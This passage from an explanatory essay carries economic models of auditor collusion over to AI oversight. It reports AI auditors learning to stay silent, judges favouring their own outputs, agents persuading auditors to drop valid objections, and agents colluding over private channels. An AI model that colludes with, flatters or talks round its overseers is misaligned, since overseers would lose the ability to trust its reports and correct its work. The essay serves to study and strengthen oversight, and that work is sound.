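The last rule prevents a developer from making the auditor's fee conditional on a favourable report, as a plant in Gujarat could. But a developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different auditor the following year. Under the Act, the state does not assign auditors, set their fees or limit how long a developer can keep the same one. Gujarat's old system also lacked the first two safeguards, but it was stricter about rotation.

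There are reasons to expect audits of frontier AI developers to be better than those Gujarat's control plants received. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the developer has to publish it with redactions. A publicly named auditor has more to lose from a false report than one whose work sits unread in a regulator's files. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in markets with few firms can have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but that recent US history shows this is not enough without oversight. Gujarat's yearly lottery would not suit every kind of audit. The researchers suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in finance. This probably applies to frontier AI developers too.

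The Illinois auditor also answers a narrower question than the Gujarat auditors did. The Act requires a developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the audit checks whether the developer has complied. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming that companies meet their own standards. An auditor can establish from documents and interviews whether a developer ran the tests it promised. A truthful report that it did would not prove that the model is safe, since the tests may have been poor.

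If a state pays auditors itself, it still has to decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI companies can see how thorough an auditor is before deciding how carefully to behave. A flat payment does not encourage thorough audits if the government can't tell them from cheap ones, because cheap audits are more profitable. Paying auditors for each violation they catch also works badly, because companies behave well in front of a thorough auditor, who then finds and earns little. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time, except when evidence emerges that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. Their model covers auditors who skimp on the work, but not companies that bribe auditors to overlook violations.

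Their scheme needs someone who can discover what an auditor missed, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The Illinois Act has no equivalent of the back-check. Developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to get an audit, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report.

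## Punishing collusion and checking one auditor with another

Illinois will fine developers but not their auditors. A developer will pay its auditor more for a false report when an honest one would lead to a larger fine.

### Heavier punishment raises the bribe

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor's reports about a manager who knows the business better than they do. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager will offer, and therefore the amount the shareholders have to spend to keep the auditor honest. The shareholders therefore do best with less than the strongest possible deterrent. This holds even if audits are free, nobody minds risk and there is no limit on how severe the punishment can be.

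In the earlier example, where the factory's stake was 10 and 60% of each side payment reached the auditor, the owner paid the auditor a reward of 6 for proof of low costs and kept 4. If the owner also threatens to dismiss the factory's manager, and dismissal would hurt as much as losing another 5, the stake rises to 15 and the reward to 9, so the owner keeps only 1. If the punishment hurts as much as losing 7, the reward costs more than the proof saves.

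A fine costs the owner less than an equally painful dismissal because it can help fund the auditor's reward. But a factory can't pay more than it has, and the heaviest punishments, such as prison, bring the owner no money.

Punishment is still useful, because the owner would never have to pay the larger reward if the threat kept every manager honest. But an imperfect audit may sometimes produce evidence against a manager who did nothing wrong, and the owner then owes the reward anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée also find that auditors are worth having only if they have good information and the punishment gives the manager a lot to lose. If the punishment is too heavy, though, it becomes expensive to keep the auditor honest.

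In AI training, rewards and penalties are numbers in a reward function, so developers could give an AI auditor a very large reward for reporting faults without spending any money. But a large reward also encourages the auditor to invent faults, unless somebody can check its reports.

### Tolerating some collusion

An owner may do better to let some auditors take bribes. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter bribery, the owner has to reward every auditor who refuses a bribe, including the honest ones who would have refused anyway. Allowing bribery saves those rewards, but it weakens the threat of punishment because dishonest auditors will hide what they find.

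In the factory example, deterring bribery leaves the owner 4 each time an auditor finds proof. If the owner offers no reward, honest auditors still hand over their proof and the owner keeps 10, while dishonest auditors sell theirs and the owner gets nothing. Tolerating bribery leaves the owner more on average once more than 40% of auditors are honest. With the threat of dismissal, deterrence leaves the owner only 1, so tolerance is better once more than 10% are honest. If the punishment hurts as much as losing 7, tolerance is better if any auditors are honest. This calculation agrees with Kofman and Lawarrée's general result that allowing collusion is always best when the punishment is high enough.

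The argument is about average costs. An owner who overpays for some orders can make up the loss on others, but a regulator who wants to prevent a single catastrophe can't make up for it with good results elsewhere. The argument also depends on having a mix of honest and corruptible auditors. If a developer runs many copies of one AI auditor, they may all be honest or all be corruptible.

### An auditor who has to decide whether to look

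Punishment can also fail when nobody offers a bribe, because it changes how often the auditor chooses to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to this problem. It extends the economist Gary Becker's 1968 idea that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment by having the inspector weigh costs and benefits too.

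The agent is an AI model that can gain an amount Ω by misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. It receives r_A if it passes an audit or isn't audited, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit finds that it misbehaved. The difference, r_A − r_M, is the penalty gap. The auditor loses r_audit for each audit and r_fp for a false alarm, and gains r_catch for catching misbehaviour.

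The agent gains by misbehaving if Ω is larger than the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty gap. The auditor gains by auditing if the expected reward for a catch is larger than the cost of the audit plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Neither party can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the agent always behaved well, the auditor would stop auditing to save effort, and the agent would then gain by misbehaving. The auditor would always audit an agent that always misbehaved, and with a large enough penalty gap that agent would do better to behave.

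In the only equilibrium, each party mixes its two actions so that the other has nothing to gain from changing. The probabilities are

chance of good behaviour = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp)

chance of an audit = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M).

The agent's penalty appears only in the formula for audits. With a catch reward of 3, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 1, the agent behaves well (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 50% of the time, whatever the penalty. The table adds a gain of 2 from misbehaviour and shows what happens when the principal changes either the penalty or the catch reward.

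| | Chance of an audit | Good behaviour | Bad work that no one audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty gap 4, catch reward 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Penalty gap 8, catch reward 3 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Penalty gap 4, catch reward 7 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the auditing but doesn't change how often the agent misbehaves, so the principal spends less on audits and more bad work gets through. Paying the auditor more for each catch does improve the agent's conduct. The political scientist George Tsebelis titled his 1990 article on this kind of game *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

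The result depends on the auditor being free to stop checking. In Gujarat, colleges repeated a random 20% of readings no matter how honest the auditors had become. If a principal in the example fixes audits at 50%, doubling the penalty gap from 4 to 8 raises the expected penalty for misbehaviour from 2 to 4. The gain from misbehaving stays at 2, so the agent has a clear reason to behave. A heavier penalty therefore works best when the principal commits to an inspection rate in advance.

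### Rewards that keep adapting

AI systems in training may not settle at the equilibrium because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it is generally unstable. The agent and auditor can instead cycle, with more audits leading to better behaviour, which leads to fewer audits and then worse behaviour.

The principal wants good behaviour without paying for audits. No fixed rewards can sustain this if misbehaviour brings any gain. But AI systems change their behaviour gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues propose to keep changing the rewards, so that the pair stays close to the desired state but never settles.

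The researchers tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The agent either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor saw the problem and the program, then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined to object. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program was correct.

They also wrote down how much a principal would value each outcome:

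- 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone
- 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught
- 0.1 if the agent declined
- −0.3 for a false alarm
- −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed

A separate algorithm, the controller, chose one of eight sets of training rewards for the two models, which did not train on these values directly. The researchers trained first the agent and then the auditor under that set. The controller then measured the resulting value to the principal on separate problems and chose again. It repeated this 80 times, favouring sets that had recently done well but still trying the others.

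The hallucination rate was the share of all responses in which the agent submitted a wrong program instead of declining. Under the adaptive rewards it fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best of the three main baselines, a pair trained throughout on the default set of rewards, finished at 59.8%, and the reported 52% reduction is relative to that baseline. The final rate was 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, and 62.2% when the agent was trained without an auditor.

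The default rewards failed in much the way the theory predicts. As the agent improved, the auditor had less to gain by checking its work, and partway through training it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. The auditor earned 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program, lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one, and could lose 1 for a false alarm. The agent earned 0.1 for a wrong program that got past the auditor. Both could therefore gain from the auditor's silence without exchanging anything.

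Much of the improvement under adaptive rewards came from the agent declining to answer. Training can easily make an agent decline too often. When the researchers trained an agent alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it hallucinated in only 1% of responses but declined 97.5% of the time. The agent with adaptive rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it got 86% of them wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. Declining was usually the right choice, but the model still could not solve most of the problems.

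On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the agent with adaptive rewards hallucinated 32% less than the one with rewards of 0 and 1. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems, and it did worse by the principal's own values.

It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, which is close to a simple rotation, and its final ratings put the default set third, almost level with the best. None of the baselines rotated the rewards at random. Two of the sets also rewarded the agent more for declining than the default did. With one training run per method, the experiment is good evidence that a fixed reward can make an auditor passive, but weaker evidence that the controller prevents this.

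The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, having a judge check the auditor. The judge, such as a person or a debate between AI systems, would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, so an auditor could no longer hide the agent's errors by never flagging anything. The principal would then need to trust the judge. If the agent gains 2 from misbehaving, the auditor flags nothing and the judge makes no mistakes, reviewing 10% of answers would deter the agent if the penalty gap were above 20.

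### Who audits the auditor

Anyone who checks an auditor can also take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, point out that a second auditor whom nobody watches will collude and become useless, so the principal needs a third to watch the second, a fourth to watch the third, and so on.

A longer chain of auditors does not solve the problem. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous one and any two neighbours can make a deal. If a monitor earns 10 for reporting wrongdoing, and the next monitor discovers a false accusation half the time, the punishment for inventing an accusation has to be at least 20 to make it unprofitable. But the monitor who discovers the false accusation can then take a bribe of up to 20 to stay silent, so the reward for reporting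 it also has to be at least 20. That reward requires a punishment of 40 at the next step, which in turn requires a reward of 40. The reward passes 10,000 after ten steps.

The largest rewards would rarely have to be paid, since the chain continues only as long as each monitor accuses the one before. But the monitors have to believe that somebody could pay these rewards. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, nobody in the chain investigates truthfully, assuming that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and that no monitor cares about the truth for its own sake.

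One trustworthy person can be enough to stop the regress. In Strulovici's *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), earlier investigators have a reason to be truthful if everybody expects a later one to be, because the principal can compare their reports with the later one's. Even a 10% chance that the later investigator is honest can be enough if the rewards and punishments are about ten times as large. The external auditor plays a similar role in Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model. This auditor costs money but does not collude, while the internal auditor is free but may collude. The best contract in that model may be to send the external auditor at random. In Gujarat, engineering colleges had the external auditor's role.

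The principal can also test auditors with faults it already knows about. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring. Strulovici explains how this can work in airport security. The principal occasionally asks someone to break the rules and sees whether the monitor catches them. Because the principal arranged the violation, it needs no second inspector to learn the truth. This is suitable when a fake violation does little harm and the person who commits it won't warn the monitor. AI developers could also plant known errors in an agent's work, but only the kinds of error they know how to make.

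### Two auditors in a prisoner's dilemma

Kofman and Lawarrée have two auditors check each other, so that no third auditor is needed to check them. Their scheme uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two partners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off staying loyal than betraying each other.

The owner sends two auditors to the factory at the same time. Both learn the truth and obtain hard evidence of it, which they can hide but not invent. If their reports agree, the owner neither rewards nor punishes them. If the reports differ, the owner rewards the auditor who told the truth and punishes the one who lied.

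The factory has 10 at stake and must bribe both auditors, since one honest report would ruin the fraud, so it can offer each at most 5. Suppose the owner sets both the reward and the punishment at 6. Each auditor then receives the following, on top of ordinary wages.

| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 6 |
| Take the bribe and lie | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 |

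An auditor does better by telling the truth whether the other auditor lies or is honest. The punishment of 6 stops an auditor from lying when the other is honest, and the reward of 6 stops them from both lying. Any reward and punishment above 5 would do the same. The factory can't get round this by dividing the money unevenly, because each auditor has to receive at least 6 for both to lie, and the factory has only 10.

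If both auditors are honest, nobody collects the reward or suffers the punishment, so the scheme costs the owner little beyond the second auditor's wages. A single corruptible auditor could cost the owner the full 10 that an honest report saves. Under Baliga's method of questioning the factory and auditor separately, both could safely answer no every time. The two-auditor scheme avoids this weakness because an auditor who expects the other to lie gains by exposing the lie.

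### What breaks the scheme

The first threat is repeated dealings, which Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge make collusion more likely. Suppose the factory pays each auditor a bribe of 4 and keeps 2. An auditor who exposes the other gets a reward of 6 instead of the bribe, but loses 4 on every later audit if the other never cooperates again. Staying loyal is worth more if, after each audit, the chance that the same pair will meet again is above one in three. Raising the reward to 10 increases the required chance to 60%. The owner can also avoid the problem by drawing new pairs from a large pool.

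Communication between the auditors is dangerous for a similar reason. It lets them agree to share their money or threaten to retaliate later, even though it doesn't change the payoffs in a single audit. If they can hold each other to an agreement, both will lie, because together they get 10 if both lie and only 5 if one exposes the other. Kofman and Lawarrée think that a government or large company with many auditors to choose from can keep them apart. Strulovici is less confident, because investigators at a crime scene may meet or pass information through the witnesses they interview. The authority that collects the reports may also want a particular result and secretly help the investigators agree on it, in which case somebody has to monitor the authority.

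The scheme also fails without verifiable evidence, because when two reports differ, the owner has to know which auditor lied. If the findings are only opinions, the owner can reward agreement and punish disagreement, but then two auditors can do well by always reporting that everything is fine. Strulovici points out that such outcomes, in which monitors coordinate on a report settled in advance, always exist when monitors report at the same time. Two AI auditors that make the same mistakes would agree on a wrong report even without colluding.

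Checking one auditor with another can also fail when the evidence runs out. In sports doping cases, one laboratory tests an athlete's first blood sample, and a second laboratory may later test the only other sample. Strulovici observes that the second laboratory can report whatever it likes, because there is no blood left to contradict it. The first laboratory then has no reason to be truthful either, since comparing its result with an unreliable one cannot show whether it was honest. Even with 1,000 samples, no later test can contradict the last laboratory, so the one before it has no reason to be truthful, and so on back to the first.

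A mathematical proof is different, because any number of people can check it without using it up. Strulovici shows that in such cases, rewarding self-interested investigators when later findings support them can make them truthful. Auditors can recheck some of the evidence at a factory, such as the number of stored parts, but they can't go back and measure last month's smoke.

Even when the scheme works, the owner has to pay for two audits. Suppose half of all factories have low costs and two honest auditors always find out which ones. The owner then saves an average of 5 per order. If each audit costs 2, the owner gains 1 per order, but if each costs 3, the owner loses 1. Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that this expense is the main reason such schemes are rare.

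### Sending the second auditor only sometimes

The obvious way to save money is to send a second auditor less often and punish liars more. Suppose the owner sends one auditor and, if the report is clean, sends another auditor half the time. Neither auditor knows who went first. An auditor who accepts a bribe then has a 50% chance of being exposed if the other is honest, so a punishment above 20 makes any bribe the factory can afford not worth taking.

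But this reasoning assumes that the second auditor will be honest. If each auditor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects exposure, and the size of the punishment no longer matters. The only remaining reason to refuse the bribe is the reward for exposing the other auditor, and only the second auditor can earn it.

An auditor who expects bribery but does not know whether they are first or second has a one in three chance of being second, so even with a reward of 10, refusing the bribe is worth only 3.33 on average. The factory expects to pay one and a half bribes per order, so it can offer up to 6.67 each time. Kofman and Lawarrée prove that collusion remains possible however often the owner sends the second auditor, even with an infinite punishment. Collusion also leaves the factory and both auditors better off than honesty would, so they have good reason to expect it of one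 another.

A larger reward could prevent this, but Kofman and Lawarrée cap it at the factory's stake. If exposing a fraud paid more than the fraud was worth, the factory and an auditor could arrange an exposure and share the profit.

Telling the second auditor that they are second does not help if the owner always does so. An auditor who knows they are second can see that the first took a bribe, and will demand as much as the reward for exposing it. If the reward is 9, the factory can pay 9 and still have 1 left. The first auditor, knowing that the factory will bribe the second, does not expect to be exposed and will accept almost any bribe.

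The solution is to tell the second auditor that they are second only some of the time, and not to tell the factory when this happens. An auditor who knows they are second can be sure of the reward, so they will refuse any smaller bribe. The factory can't tell which auditors know this, and it can't afford to offer every auditor a bribe as large as the reward. The first auditor now runs a real risk of exposure, so the threat of punishment deters collusion again.

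Suppose the owner sends the second auditor half the time, tells half of those auditors that they are second, and sets the reward at 9 and the punishment at 25. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, an auditor who does not know the order will ask for a bribe of at least 6.8, but the factory can offer at most 6, so the bribe fails. The punishment has to exceed 21 to prevent the bribe. At 15, for example, the auditor would accept 4.8, which the factory could pay.

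With this uncertainty in place, a heavier punishment does let the owner save on audits. If the owner sends a second auditor only 20% of the time, still tells half of them and raises the reward to 9.5, the punishment has to exceed 80.5. This still works only if the auditors can't coordinate and their evidence is verifiable.

Kofman and Lawarrée suggest the method for organisations that cannot bring in outside auditors. Their example is the US Internal Revenue Service, where a congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups by senior managers. The law prevented the service from releasing tax returns outside the Treasury, so it was almost impossible for outsiders to check its work. Its own staff could check one another if the service could keep them from learning who had audited first.

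## Agents and auditors that are both AI systems

An AI auditor has no obvious use for a bribe, a favour or a future job at the factory. If the agent is also an AI system, neither party has a use for money, so there is no side payment for the owner to outbid. But the owner can still receive a false report. Training may reward both systems when the report looks good, or both may make the same mistakes. The auditor may also favour work that resembles its own, and the agent may persuade it to change its judgement.

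A reader of Christiano's story asked whether its AI systems were all on the same team. Christiano thought not, and expected them to compete all the time, mostly in ordinary ways, such as marketing rival burger chains. But if many of the systems prefer an outcome in which people have a false picture of the world, he expected them to tend to bring it about, unless something such as an inspector AI had both a reason and a way to expose them. He had no strong view on whether this would involve explicit coordination.

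### Scores that rise with a good report

Suppose developers train the factory's system to raise the audited value of its output, and train the auditing system on how satisfied owners are with its reports. Owners like good news until they learn it was false, so a flattering report raises both scores. Training then strengthens flattery in both systems, even if they never exchange messages. Something similar happened in Agarwal and colleagues' programming experiment, where the auditor learned to stay silent.

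Older evidence from pricing software shows that learning systems can reach a joint gain without an agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being programmed to collude. In a later simulation, Chica and colleagues penalised a program whenever its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. This worked because the designers could see every price, whereas a factory's owner needs an auditor because the true value of the output is harder to see.

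Some developers also use one model as both agent and auditor, by having it grade answers and then training it on those grades. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that such a model may get better at satisfying its own preferences instead of at the task. Developers can avoid this by scoring the auditor only on cases where they know the truth, but that doesn't help with faults that neither the auditor nor the developers can detect.

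### The same mistakes

An auditor that shares the agent's blind spots will approve bad work in good faith. This is closer to error than to collusion, but the owner receives the same false report. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first accepts false claims at a rate p₁ and the second at a rate p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

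chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If an agent and its auditor each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%. Switching to an auditor whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the agent's lowers it to 7.2%, while switching to one that accepts half as many false claims, with the correlation still at 0.3, lowers it to 5.6%. In this example, a more accurate auditor helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the agent's.

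Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice. They had 15 models from five families judge the same claims as true or false. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, both models in an average pair accepted 13% of the false claims. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity, which lowered the figure to 9%, almost entirely because the verdicts were more accurate. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between these classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly. The models gave one-word answers without reasoning first, so the figures may not hold for a long, careful audit.

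Larger panels of AI judges suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of questions.

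Some of these shared errors may be reasonable dissent, because people often disagree about such questions and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But models also give the same wrong answers to exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

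Progress in AI may make this worse in one respect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors can still fall. But the remaining errors are harder to find by comparing models, and the two-auditor scheme, which rewards an auditor for exposing the other's lie, doesn't help when both make the same error.

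Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that one auditor built on a different model is better than any number built on the agent's own. If a flaw in a shared model makes the agent and every auditor miss the same 10% of faults, a thousand auditors will let that 10% through. If an agent and an auditor on different models each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% escape both. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that independence is an assumption. At the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured across model families, the 4% becomes 8.2%, which is only slightly better than the 10% missed with a shared model in this example.

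### Judges that favour work like their own

An AI judge may also be more lenient towards its own work than towards others'. Pombal and colleagues tested this by having twelve models write programs and then judge whether each program would pass a series of tests. The researchers could check these verdicts by running the tests. For the tests that a program failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

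Eight of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient towards their own programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to excuse a failure in its own program as in another model's, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so it probably excused other models' failures very rarely, which makes the ratio large. On a second set of tasks, with simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges showed only a slight bias, which could have been due to chance. A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias on these tasks but did not remove it.

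An AI judge can favour its own work without being told who wrote it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every AI judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship is not much of a safeguard. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family, by about the same amount. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges also gave higher scores to unrelated models that behaved more like them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

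Some of this apparent favouritism is ordinary error. A judge's wrong answers are usually to questions it finds hard, and it will also find it hard to judge other answers to those questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge preferred that one just as often, it was not favouring itself. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance under this test. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own inferior answer 39% of the time, but only 7 percentage points remained after the correction. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answer 44% of the time, and 23 points remained.

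The bias is therefore real for some models but much smaller than early studies suggested. An owner can deal with favouritism by using an unrelated judge, but a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad needs more ability or better evidence.

### Auditors that the agent talks round

The agent can also persuade an auditor that objected at first. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an essay on AI governance, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases in which an AI agent had some evidence for a decision but not enough to satisfy the rules. In one type of case, the agent tried to certify a model that had met its overall target but performed badly for some small-business customers. When the auditor noticed the gap, the agent conceded that the evidence was incomplete and suggested disclosing the weakness and testing further. The auditor sometimes then changed its verdict to compliant.

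The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the agent could not reply. When the agent could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection without new evidence 12% of the time. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. The difference between auditing with and without replies is only suggestive, because 25 cases is a small sample. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases.

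Experiments with AI referees for scientific papers have had similar results. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI referees on real submissions to a 2025 machine learning conference. The referees gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers became less accurate after reading authors' rebuttals.

How an argument is presented to the auditor also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer. The model was more likely to accept that answer when it came as a user's follow-up objection than when it had to choose between the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning also made the model more likely to accept the other answer, even when the reasoning's conclusion was wrong.

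An AI auditor may adopt the agents' conclusions even when they don't argue for them. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) built a supply chain of six AI agents, introduced a fault at one step and asked an AI auditor where it had started. Each agent could say in its report where it suspected the fault began. In one version of the chain, no agent suspected the true source in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found the source 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with 20% for guessing. It found the source 60.3% of the time from the original documents.

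Deleting the line that stated each agent's suspicion raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agent had suspected the wrong step, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% where the agent had suspected the right one. At these rates, the deletion improves overall accuracy if the agents are wrong in more than about 26% of cases. An auditor that ignores every explanation will reject some correct ones, so an owner who wants accurate reports can't simply train it never to change its mind.

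### Looking for explicit coordination

None of these failures requires an agreement, but AI agents might also make one. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents that shared a task, such as transferring hospital patients, dividing up software work or scheduling meetings. It compared the results of teams in which two members had a private channel with those of teams that had only a public one.

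They measured collusion by what the agents did and by what they wrote. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If each member of the pair could have earned 1 more and each of the others could have earned 3 more, the advantage is 2. An AI judge also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

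When the agents were not told to collude, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested, but raised the judge's score by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward, each measure rose in 15 of the 19 models. Some agents planned to favour each other but then often chose actions that did not, which the researchers call colluding "on paper".

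The result for uninstructed agents is weak. If the channel made no difference, so that increases were as likely as decreases, 11 or more of 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also note that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel to talk on. The experiment is better evidence that models will collude when someone gives them a reason to. Its agents were teammates rather than a worker and its auditor, so it doesn't show how often an AI auditor would collude with the system it inspects.

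### Which human remedies carry over

Idowu and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent of each measure that people use against collusion, and found one for many of them. A fine becomes a penalty in the reward function, and a ban becomes the loss of access to tools or other agents. Sealed bids become interactions in which each agent acts before seeing what the others have done. Staff rotation becomes a regular change of model versions and partners. These are mostly proposals, and few have evidence as direct as the pricing simulation.

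Other measures depend on facts about people that do not hold for AI systems. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to particular executives, but nobody can easily identify which part of a neural network, or which episode of its training, produced a collusive result. A ban on a company director stays with that person, but a developer can alter a banned model by 1% and release it under a new name. The first problem matters less while a developer is still training the system, because a penalty changes the system's behaviour whether or not anyone can locate the cause. Both problems matter more to a regulator dealing with models that others have built.

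Leniency programmes, which spare the first member of a cartel to confess, may be the hardest to transfer to AI systems. A system that learned to collude by trial and error may not represent its behaviour as collusion, in which case it could not confess to it. A system that understands the programme could file false reports to earn the reward, and a regulator may struggle to check them.

Even the measures that carry over were designed for parties who know they are cheating. A larger penalty for collusion doesn't correct a mistake the auditor makes unknowingly. Rotating auditors doesn't help if the new auditor is another copy of the same model, and helps little if it is a different model that makes similar errors.

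### What an owner can do only to an AI auditor

AI auditors also have advantages over human ones. An owner can copy an AI auditor, test it on thousands of known frauds, retrain it when it fails and prevent it from communicating with the agent. A human auditor would remember the tests, resent some of them and probably meet the factory's managers.

The owner of an AI auditor can copy it and question it twice without the first answer influencing the second. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the owner can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.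 It missed errors that the models made consistently.

Examples of known fraud also help auditors detect new fraud, especially when the new cases resemble the old ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples to identify false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim from the same kind of material as the training examples, it rated the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On unfamiliar material, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining probably has the same limit, because developers can only correct the failures they know about.

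The most direct way to keep an agent from persuading its auditor is to deny them contact. The audit loses little if the auditor can work from original documents, as Arslan's could, but denying contact has no effect on mistakes or preferences that the two systems acquired in training. Its value also depends on who produced the documents. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the agent and who could have altered the evidence, and they use the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. By that rule, an auditor that never speaks to the factory is still a poor check if the factory writes the records the auditor reads.

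## What more sensors can and cannot show

A sensor can give the owner a record that neither the factory nor the auditor wrote. Tirole's engineer was useless partly because the owner had no other source of information about quality. A meter on the loading dock or a camera over the assembly line could supply one. Each added sensor also makes fraud harder, because a false report has to agree with one more record.

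### The price of fooling one more sensor

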